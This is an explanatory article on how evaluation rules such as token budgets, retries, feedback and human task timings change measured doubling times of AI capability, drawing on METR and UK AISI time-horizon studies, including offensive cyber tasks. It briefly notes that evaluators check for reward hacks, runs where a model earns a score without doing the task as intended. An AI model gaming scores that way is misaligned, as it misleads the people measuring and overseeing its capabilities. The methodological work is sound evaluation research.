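# How evaluation protocol choices change measured trends in AI progress

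## How a capability trend line is made and how test rules can change its slope

An AI capability trend is a line fitted to the test results of successive AI models, plotted against the models' release dates. Researchers usually summarise it as a doubling time, the time the fitted measure of capability takes to double. A claim such as "AI capability doubles every four months" depends on both the models and the evaluation protocol, which is the set of rules for the test: how many tokens (small chunks of text) a model may read and write in one attempt, what software gives it tools, how often it may retry, which tasks count, how a scorer recognises success and what success rate the tester requires. Changing these rules can raise or lower the line for the same models, and sometimes make it steeper or flatter.

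The best-known capability trend line comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which measures models' "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that METR predicts the model will complete 50% of the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an AI system can run unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

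Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They wanted a vertical axis that would stay useful as models improved. An ordinary benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, so early models fail nearly all of it and the best models solve nearly all of it a few years later. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a co-author of the paper, recalled that researchers had until then compared old and new benchmarks by intuition.

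The 2025 paper found that the horizons of frontier models, those among the most capable at their release, had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and that of OpenAI's o3 was 110 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has since superseded the 207-day estimate, using a larger set of tasks and putting the doubling time for models since 2023 at 131 days. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

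### Timing people, then running models

METR begins with a fixed collection of tasks, called a task suite. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps that take one to 30 seconds, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do almost nothing longer. One three-second task is to identify which of four file names is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-chip code that makes a trading program run 30 times faster.

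Researchers then time skilled people doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, mostly by contractors with about five years of relevant experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, calculated by averaging their logarithms and converting back, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable human times.

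Kwa and colleagues discarded failed attempts, partly because METR's pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess or give up early. But on long tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and people who finish a hard task tend to be faster. They therefore suspect that their time ratings for long tasks are too short.

Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, raised a different worry. Solving a simple differential equation may take someone who knows how about as long as multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand, yet far fewer people can do it at all. Rein answered that METR factors out expertise on purpose. The resulting measure is closer to the number of actions a task requires. Rein thought this might be informative about agency, but called it an open area.

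METR puts each model inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs its loop of actions. In the 2025 paper, most models shared one basic scaffold, but OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 got different ones because they seemed to struggle with tool use. Each model attempted each task about eight times, with token limits high enough that success rates levelled off for most models. For tasks with continuous scores, the researchers set a pass mark near human performance and counted lower scores as failures. METR now makes six runs per task. Its staff also look for reward hacks, runs in which a model earns the score without doing the work as intended, and re-score them where necessary.

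### From pass rates to a horizon

Each model now has a pass rate on tasks of many lengths, high on the short ones and low on the long ones. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to these results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), log is the natural logarithm, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t = h, the term in brackets is zero and σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon.

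The other parameter, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is equivalent to saying that the odds of success are (h/t)^β, so doubling a task's length divides the odds by 2^β. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80% the factor is (1/4)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1 and a sixteenth when β = 0.5. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1. The formula also shows why METR does not report a 99% horizon. At β = 1, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 73 seconds, and measuring that would require a great many very short tasks, almost none of them faulty.

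The fitted curve has only two parameters, so its two ends cannot be adjusted separately. As METR (2026) pointed out in a note on the method's limits, a model that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. A predicted 50% success rate also combines very different results on individual tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

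The curve comes from item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that jointly estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of test items. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is σ(b(ability − difficulty)), where the slope b is specific to each item. Kwa and colleagues gave each model its own slope instead, and replaced estimated difficulty with the logarithm of human time. Ability then becomes log h, where h is the model's horizon in minutes or hours, and one model's horizon no longer depends on how other models did. This requires human time to be a good proxy for difficulty. On METR's tasks it is a fairly good one, since its logarithm accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. Some of the remaining error is shared by all models, because some tasks are harder for every model than expected from their length.

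### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to fit a straight line to log2 h against release date. Each unit of log2 h is one doubling, so if the line rises by 1/T per month, the doubling time is T months. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. The exponential growth is therefore a finding, not an assumption built into the success curve.

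Every step involves choices that a careful tester could have made differently.

| Step | What the result depends on | Choice in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Field of work, range of lengths, quality filters | 170 tasks, mostly software, from 1 second to 30 hours |
| Human times | Who does the tasks, their prior knowledge of the project, treatment of failures | Skilled contractors with little context; geometric mean of successes |
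| Model runs | Token budget, time limit, scaffold, retries, feedback, number of runs | About 8 runs per task; one basic scaffold for most models |
| Scoring | Pass mark, treatment of cheating | Pass mark near human performance |
| Success curve | Shape, one β per model or one for all, weights on tasks | Logistic; one β per model; less weight on tasks from large families of similar ones |
| Horizon | Required success rate | 50%, with 80% as a check |
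| Trend | Models, dates, shape of the line | 12 frontier models, 2019 to 2025; straight line through log horizons |

### Level effects and slope effects

Suppose a tester changes one of these choices and a model's horizon comes out k times as long. On the log2 scale the change adds log2 k to that model's point. If the old line rises at 1/T, the new one rises at

1/T′ = 1/T + d(log2 k)/dt

where t now stands for release date and T′ is the new doubling time. When k is the same for every model the last term is zero. The line moves up or down and the doubling time stays as it was: a level effect. When k grows with release date the new rules help newer models more and the doubling time shrinks, and when k falls with release date it lengthens. Both are slope effects. For a least-squares line the identity is exact, provided that both protocols cover the same models with the same weights; the last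 term is then the slope of log2 k regressed on release date.

If two models released a year apart have horizons of one hour and eight hours, the horizon has doubled three times in 12 months, so the doubling time T is four months. The table shows the same two models under two protocol changes and extends each trend line to two more distant thresholds.

| Protocol | Older model | Newer model | Doubling time | Months from newer model to 128 hours | Months to 2,048 hours |
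|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 hour | 8 hours | 4 months | 16 | 32 |
| Both horizons × 3 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 4 months | 9.7 | 25.7 |
| Older × 2, newer × 4 | 2 hours | 32 hours | 3 months | 6 | 18 |

Tripling both horizons brings every threshold forward by the same amount, T·log2 k = 4 × 1.585, or about 6.3 months. In the last row, log2 k rises from 1 to 2 over the year, so 1/T′ = 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 and the doubling time falls from four months to three. The difference from the original forecast then grows with the threshold, from 10 months earlier at 128 hours to 14 months earlier at 2,048 hours.

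Forecasters should care more about test rules that change a trend's slope than about those that only shift its level. Kwa and colleagues worked through an example using o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's measured horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

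In the 2025 data, the choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate changed the level of the trend but barely affected its slope. The horizons differed by a factor of four to six, but the doubling times were 207 and 204 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) converts the gap into calendar time. A factor of four is two doublings, so at seven months per doubling, models would reach 80% reliability after 14 months on tasks they could already do at 50%. The slope barely changed because, in the p-horizon formula, changing p multiplies every horizon by the same number if β is the same for all models. The slope can change only if β drifts with release date.

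A similar rule applies to the human times used to measure task length. The success curve depends only on the ratio of h to t, so multiplying every task length by ten multiplies every horizon by ten and leaves the doubling time unchanged. The choice of people to time can easily change task lengths by about that much. On a handful of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. An error that varies with task length can change the doubling time, because older models have their horizons among the short tasks and newer models among the long ones. If METR's time ratings for long tasks are too short, its 2025 trend understated the pace of progress.

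Kwa and colleagues found a large slope effect of this sort when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes from open-source projects. Models from 2024 gave a doubling time of 143 days on METR's tasks and around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4 1106, from November 2023, had a horizon of 8.56 minutes on METR's tasks and 1.18 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, so k was 0.14. For o1, which OpenAI released in full 13 months later, the horizons were 39.21 and 51.21 minutes, so k was 1.3. Between these two models, log2 k rose by 3.2, which by the identity shortens the doubling time from 5.9 months on METR's tasks to 2.4 months on SWE-bench Verified.

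Much of the difference in slope probably comes from how task times were estimated. SWE-bench Verified uses annotators' estimates of how long a fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase, and METR converted the category "under 15 minutes" to 3.9 minutes. When METR's contractors tried four fixes from that category, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two fixes from the one-to-four-hour category took two to three hours, about as the annotators had expected. Estimates that are too short only for easy tasks lower the measured time horizons of weak models but barely change those of strong models, which makes the trend line steeper. Six tasks are weak evidence, and the two suites also differ in content, but this error would change the slope in the observed direction.

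Slope effects can also be small. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the curve fit that discourages extreme parameter values. The fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less (METR, 2026). If the cut grew from nothing to 20% over two years of releases, it would lengthen a four-month doubling time to about 4.2 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that varying the treatment of human times changed the trend's level more than its slope. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3, while no variation of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would change the slope.

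Errors shared by all models distort the slope less than the level. If a suite's tasks are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon rises, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than any single model's horizon. Measuring how a change of rules affects the slope requires at least two models with well-separated release dates, each run under both sets of rules, because a single model gives only one value of k and no information about the slope. Even then, if the models are a year apart and each k is independently uncertain by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, a measured doubling time of four months could plausibly be anywhere from 3.3 to 5.2 months.

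## Token budgets: cyber time horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated time horizons on cybersecurity tasks at two token budgets. With 50 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million, the frontier horizon was about seven times as long, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper.

### The task suite and the cap

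AISI published the capped measurement in May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The measurement uses a "narrow cyber suite" of self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The exercises test skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and cover only part of what a real attack involves. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the full suite has 96 tasks, and AISI uses 70 of them for historical comparisons. Of those 70, a technical person with little security experience can typically solve 18, and eight require more than ten years of experience in the field.

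Each task has an estimated completion time for a human expert. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. The longest task in May took 12 hours. Only six took eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for those. AISI reported horizons at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. At that rate, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

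That figure holds for a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, which an agent can use up faster than one might expect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) explains that AISI's token budgets include what a model reads as well as what it writes. An agent normally rereads its working history at every step, so once that history reaches 50,000 tokens, 2.5 million tokens allow at most 50 more steps.

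AISI knew that the cap understated what models could do, but kept it so that results would stay comparable over time and horizons would stay measurable. Estimating an 80% horizon requires tasks long enough that the model's success rate falls below 80%. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon for them. Even with the cap, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

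In February 2026, AISI estimated that frontier models' cyber time horizons under the token cap had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend.

### What changed at 50 million tokens

In March 2026 AISI had already reported signs that its budget was too small, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and the security company Irregular tested models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of each organisation's private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used a form of compaction, which condenses an agent's history so that a long run fits into the model's context window. Older and newer models both gained from the larger budgets, but newer ones gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million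 tokens.

AISI's July 2026 reanalysis, *More compute, more capability*, turned such results into time horizons. AISI fitted success curves to "token-censored" success rates, in which a run counts as a success at 2.5 million tokens only if the model solved the task before using that many. A single long run can thus supply a result for every smaller budget.

| Measure on the narrow cyber suite | 2.5M tokens | 50M tokens | Change |
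|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon of one recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours | 6 times as long |
| 80% horizon at the current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours | 7 times as long |
| Doubling time, models of the past year | 67 to 91 days | 40 to 50 days | Trend about 60% steeper |

The 60% figure comes from AISI's text, and the doubling times in days come from an article about the reanalysis in The Decoder, a technology news site. Even the capped doubling time is much shorter than 4.7 months, because this trend line covers only models from the past year.

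Censoring has an advantage over running each model twice. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of the cost of security agents, argues that budget comparisons are most credible when the researcher imposes the lower budget on a completed run. The model, the task and the random variation in the run are then the same at both budgets. An error in a task's human time also affects both horizons, although it won't cancel completely when the two horizons fall among tasks of different lengths.

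But cutting off a long run at 2.5 million tokens may give a different result from setting that limit in advance, because a model that knows it has few tokens left may hurry or submit its best guess. METR saw something similar in November 2025. Some models' scores jumped near the end of their budgets, when they got a reminder to submit. If AISI's models would have scored higher under a real 2.5-million-token limit, censoring exaggerates the gap between the budgets.

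The 14-hour figure is also less reliable than the two-hour one. It is longer than the longest task in May's suite, which takes 12 hours, and two months earlier AISI had found that it could not calculate horizons without the cap. The July analysis used a penalised fit, which gives a finite horizon even for a model that solves nearly every task, but that horizon depends partly on the penalty. METR's regularization mistake inflated recent horizons more than early ones, which shows that the penalty can change the slope of a trend as well as individual horizons.

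### Why a cap holds back newer models most

A fixed token budget doesn't shorten every model's horizon by the same factor, so it changes the measured growth rate as well as the level. AISI's explanation starts with the number of tokens that tasks require. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one against the human completion time. The points followed a power law, with tokens proportional to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Using the lowest token count for each task helps separate the work the task requires from an agent's wasted effort.

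Agents therefore tend to run out of budget on long tasks first. One of AISI's cyber ranges, a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. If every task had the same ratio, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would stop agents on tasks longer than about 100 minutes, while 50 million would be enough for tasks of up to 33 hours. Tasks at Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon would need only 400,000 tokens, so the lower cap would hardly affect its measured horizon. For a model able to do ten-hour tasks, the same cap would remove most of the measured horizon, which would flatten the line joining the two models.

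The number of tokens needed per hour of human time varies widely between tasks. Mythos Preview solved the suite's 12-hour task within 2.5 million tokens, or at most about 210,000 tokens per human hour, a seventh of the rate on The Last Ones. The cap therefore limited Mythos Preview on tasks other than the six longest. Human time predicts token needs across hundreds of tasks, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular task will fit into a budget.

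AISI's illustrations of the law are hard to reconcile with its exponent. In them, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. With an exponent of 1, an hour-long task should need 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the illustrations imply about a thousand times as many. The illustrations may be imprecise, or the exponent may describe how human time grows with tokens instead of how tokens grow with human time.

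The second reason is that newer models make better use of the extra tokens. Before November 2025, according to AISI, many models plateaued quickly because they lost track of their progress, failed to recover from mistakes or planned badly over long runs. Extra tokens mostly made those runs more expensive. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, reports an extreme case on Cybench, a public set of cyber tasks. One agent hit its 2.5-million-token limit in about 81% of its failed runs, yet raising the simulated budget to five million barely improved its success rate. Hitting a cap is therefore weak evidence that the cap caused the failure, and testers need to check whether a larger budget raises the success rate.

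AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on its cyber ranges and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Newer models also performed better at a fixed budget. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the corporate network range, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

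That second result suggests that gains in token efficiency work against the slope effect. If newer models need fewer tokens for the same work, they can do more under a fixed cap. The cap restricts newer models more than older ones only if the length of the tasks they have the skill to do grows faster than the number of tokens needed for a given task falls. Once a cap binds on most of the tasks near a model's horizon, the capped trend largely measures token efficiency. AISI's capped horizons still doubled every 67 to 91 days, which suggests that efficiency was also improving quickly.

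### The elasticity of the horizon

An elasticity expresses how strongly one quantity responds to proportional changes in another. If a horizon rises from h₁ to h₂ when the budget rises from B₁ to B₂, the average elasticity over that range is

ε = ln(h₂/h₁) / ln(B₂/B₁)

For the current frontier, the elasticity ε is ln 7 / ln 20, or about 0.65, so doubling the token budget multiplies the horizon by 2^0.65, or about 1.57. If the elasticity were constant between the two budgets, a cap of 10 million tokens would give a horizon of about 4.9 hours. The recent model whose horizon rose sixfold had an elasticity of 0.60.

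These values are lower than they would be if tokens were the only obstacle. Suppose a model could solve any task given enough tokens, and a task of human length t needed a number of tokens proportional to t^a. The model's horizon at a budget of B tokens would then be proportional to B^(1/a). With AISI's exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 as a, the elasticity would be 1.0 to 1.4, and a twentyfold budget would lengthen the horizon 20 to 72 times. If that exponent instead describes human time as a function of tokens, the elasticity would be 0.7 to 1.0. The measured 0.65 is below both ranges, so some failures near the frontier must come from something more tokens do not fix.

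Elasticity also separates level effects from slope effects. Raising the budget twentyfold multiplies a horizon by k = 20^ε, so the doubling time changes only if ε drifts with release date:

1/T′ = 1/T + log2(20) × dε/dt

Correcting a doubling time therefore takes an older model's elasticity as well as a current one's.

AISI's published figures allow a rough check on that older elasticity. If the ratio between the two frontier horizons is seven now and has been growing at the rate implied by the two slopes, we can calculate what it was a year earlier. That earlier ratio should be at least one, because cutting runs off at the smaller token budget can remove successes but not add them.

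| Doubling time at 2.5M | Doubling time at 50M | Doublings added to the gap in a year | Implied gap a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 days | 57 days (60% steeper) | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 79 days | 49 days (60% steeper) | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 67 days | 42 days (60% steeper) | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 79 days | 45 days (middle of both reported ranges) | 3.5 | 0.6 |

The reported figures are barely consistent with one another. If the doubling time at 2.5 million tokens is 79 days, the middle of the reported range, then a trend 60% steeper at 50 million tokens implies that the larger budget made almost no difference a year ago. An even steeper trend would imply that the larger budget shortened time horizons back then, which is impossible. Yet in AISI's March tests, older models also gained substantially from more tokens. If the larger budget had already doubled time horizons a year ago, the doubling time at 50 million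 tokens could be no shorter than about 57 days, making the trend at most 39% steeper.

The tight fit could have innocent explanations. AISI rounded its horizons, and a fitted line need not pass exactly through today's horizons of two and 14 hours. The line may also cover less than a full year. AISI's comparison includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and if the line begins there, it spans about ten months at most. The implied starting gap, at the middle of both reported ranges, is then 0.9 instead of 0.6. The direction of the slope effect is well supported because it appears in both AISI's and Irregular's tests. Its size is much less certain, and 60% is near the top of the range consistent with the other figures.

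Even 50 million tokens may be too few, since all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on 71 of AISI's cyber tasks were still improving at that cap. The models received feedback on whether their answers were correct.

### Lyptus Research's cyber horizons

A second cyber study found that token budget had a similar effect. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, applied METR's method to 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 452* that the study drew on seven existing benchmarks, including Cybench. Horizons at a 50% success rate had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The two most recent frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

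Those results came from a budget of two million tokens. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* also describes this change. The elasticity of the horizon with respect to the token budget is ln(10.5/3.1) / ln 5, or 0.76, slightly above AISI's. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, the increase equals ten months of progress.

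But rerunning failures gives the model a second chance as well as a larger budget. If each attempt at a task had the same independent chance of success, p, rerunning every failure once at the old budget would raise the success rate from p to 1 − (1 − p)². With β = 1 in METR's success curve, that alone would make the 50% horizon 2.4 times as long. This is an extreme case, because agents fail many tasks on every attempt, and retrying those doesn't help. Still, part of Lyptus's 3.4-fold increase could come from the retry. AISI's censoring avoids this problem.

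The researchers took the increase as a sign that they were underestimating the rate of progress. They probably did underestimate GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon, but one model's increase doesn't show that the doubling time is shorter than they estimated, since an older model might have gained just as much from ten million tokens.

A June 2026 study applied a much tighter restriction, allowing models no written reasoning, and found that their time horizons doubled every 373 days, compared with 182 days for METR's horizons. The two estimates come from different tasks, and a change of tasks alone can alter a doubling time by that much, as it did between METR's suite and SWE-bench Verified. If the difference were due entirely to written reasoning, the advantage from working through a problem in text would have doubled about once a year.

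### METR's budgets in 2025

METR had reached a different answer to the same problem. In early 2025 it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet two million tokens per attempt, a limit intended to be high enough not to restrict performance. Agents' performance seemed to level off well before that limit. METR raised it for later models, to 16 million tokens for o3 and 32 million for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, the highest it had used until then.

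Part of that last increase, to 32 million tokens, compensated for OpenAI's interface for the model, which made METR's scaffold use more tokens per action. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used its budget productively but gained only modestly beyond five million tokens. It concluded that the models it had tested were unlikely to benefit from a larger budget.

METR's and AISI's findings are compatible if models with longer time horizons need larger token budgets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 54 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was two hours and 42 minutes. At 1.5 million tokens per human hour, the rate from The Last Ones, tasks of those lengths would need 1.4 million and four million tokens. The first figure is within METR's original limit, and the second is close to the point where the gains became modest. The rate comes from a single cyber range, so this agreement may be a coincidence.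 But the calculation illustrates how two million tokens could be ample for a model in early 2025 and far too few a year later, when a 16-hour task would need 24 million.

Models also became better at recovering from errors in long runs, and compaction let them continue after their context windows filled up. The subject area may matter too. In March, AISI cited METR's results as a reason to doubt that its own finding would extend to all software engineering.

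The two organisations also handled token budgets differently. AISI's May trend used a fixed number of tokens, whereas METR comes closer to keeping the budget adequate, since its staff check after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. If those checks work, METR's doubling time should be less affected by the slope effect that AISI found. But the checks become harder to pass as horizons lengthen, and if they missed a shortage in the newest models, progress would look slower than it is.

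### The case for a low cap

The simplest argument for small token budgets is cost. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost about $4,800 per model. Irregular's 1,000-turn runs cost from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. A single 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6.

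Larger token budgets also bring diminishing returns. In AISI's March tests, each doubling added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further point took more tokens than the last. Irregular proposed choosing budgets by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On hard tasks, this figure falls at first as the budget grows, because more runs reach a solution, then rises as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. A budget at the lowest point is efficient, but it misses the successes that come later, so it understates the most a model can do.

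A low token cap works well for some comparisons. In July 2026 AISI still used 2.5 million tokens to match open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with earlier closed models of similar cyber ability. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four and five months earlier. AISI reports that the matches were the same at 50 million tokens on the full suite. An effect that grows with release date distorts these comparisons little, because the matched models were released within a few months of each other, but it can distort a trend line that covers a year or more.

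Supporters of low caps can also argue that a result at 100 million tokens may not reflect what an ordinary criminal could afford. McFadyen and colleagues accept that low budgets are informative about misuse by people with few resources, but a token cap is a poor substitute for a spending limit. A 100-million-token range run cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which would have paid for about 1.4 million tokens with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable on that range, so the same spending did not buy the same result. *Beyond Success Rate* set its retrospective cap in dollars instead, at $0.80 per sample for the defensive tasks, and counted paid tools as well as tokens. A dollar limit also allows more tokens as prices fall, a change that a fixed token cap does not reflect.

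A low token cap underestimates the most a well-funded group could do, which is a risky error. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at two million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. The usual alternative is to report the whole curve of success against budget. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more tokens no longer let a model complete harder tasks.

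Some curves don't need such a large budget. On the defensive tasks in *Beyond Success Rate*, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement in one run, while success on Cybench rose with budget by very different amounts for different models. DeepSeek V4-Pro's near-zero gain on Cybench was uninformative because its original run had a low limit, which left little extra spending to replay. Retrospective caps can recover results only for budgets below the original limit, so researchers who want to re-estimate an old trend at 50 million tokens have to run the old models again.

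## Retries, feedback and longer runs: seven benchmarks retested

In a June 2026 study, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI compared older and newer models while changing three rules: the token budget, the number of answers a model could submit, and whether it was told if an answer was right. Larger budgets helped newer models more on some benchmarks, which made the measured trend steeper. Extra submissions raised average scores on every benchmark where the researchers measured the effect, but gave newer models no clear advantage.

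The main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, all with the same scaffold: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model made five runs per task without feedback and five with oracle feedback. Oracle feedback showed the model whether each answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned. Without feedback, the model saw only a note that its answer had been saved. In both conditions, it could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the researchers counted the best one. An automated check ended a run if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

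The researchers also reused AISI's results from the 71 narrow cyber tasks and from The Last Ones, which five models attempted with up to 100 million tokens. Those runs all had oracle feedback, so they can't show how much the feedback contributed.

### Larger budgets

| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 86 | Up to 7.3M | 10M | +1.3 |
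| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 100 | Up to 16M | 30M | +0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 1M | 10M | +11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | +11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | +0.3 |

The gains depend on how many tokens models had to begin with. Testers already gave models many tokens on the two software benchmarks, so there was little left to gain. When AISI compared one million tokens with ten million, performance on those benchmarks rose by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

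Models vary widely around the two large averages, by roughly ten points in either direction. FrontierMath's result also comes from only 12 public problems, which newer models may have seen in training.

To check whether newer models made better use of large budgets, McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each model's score rose with additional tokens once the model had begun solving tasks. They then compared these rates with release dates using Kendall's τ, which is +1 if the newer model in every pair has the higher rate, −1 if it always has the lower one, and about 0 if the pairs split evenly. τ was 0.94 on the narrow cyber tasks, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 on the other three benchmarks in this comparison.

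Six models make only 15 pairs, so a τ of 0.60 is weak evidence. If release date made no difference, a value at least that far from zero would turn up about 14% of the time. The cyber result, from ten models, is much stronger evidence. It supports the slope effect in AISI's cyber horizons, but a forecaster shouldn't assume the same effect for medical questions or SWE-Bench Pro.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

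A newer model can score higher because it solves new tasks, succeeds more often on tasks that older models could already solve, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. They defined reach as the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes single lucky successes. They defined reliability as the share of runs that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency as the number of output tokens a solution takes.

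Between the oldest and newest models, reach rose by an estimated 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the cyber tasks and 25 on TerminalBench, but by only 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability rose by 10 to 61 points on every benchmark except HealthBench. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

Efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks. The largest gain was on the cyber tasks, where the newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens per solution as the oldest. On the tasks that every model could solve, it used 40% as many.

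These figures help explain AISI's capped cyber trend. Using a quarter of the tokens has roughly the same effect as a fourfold budget. At the elasticity of 0.65 found earlier, that would make a horizon about 2.5 times as long. But a horizon that doubles every 91 days grows 16-fold in a year, so better reach and reliability probably account for most of the growth, even under the cap.

### Repeated answers and oracle feedback

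Letting models submit more than one answer raised the average score on all five main benchmarks, by a factor of 1.11 to 1.71. The table compares the first submission with the best one. Its last two columns show whether newer models gained more percentage points from resubmitting.

| Benchmark | Best score ÷ first score | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | τ without feedback | τ with feedback |
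|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1.11 | +5.3 | +7.5 | −0.28 | +0.20 |
| TerminalBench | 1.19 | +8.4 | +12.4 | −0.28 | −0.20 |
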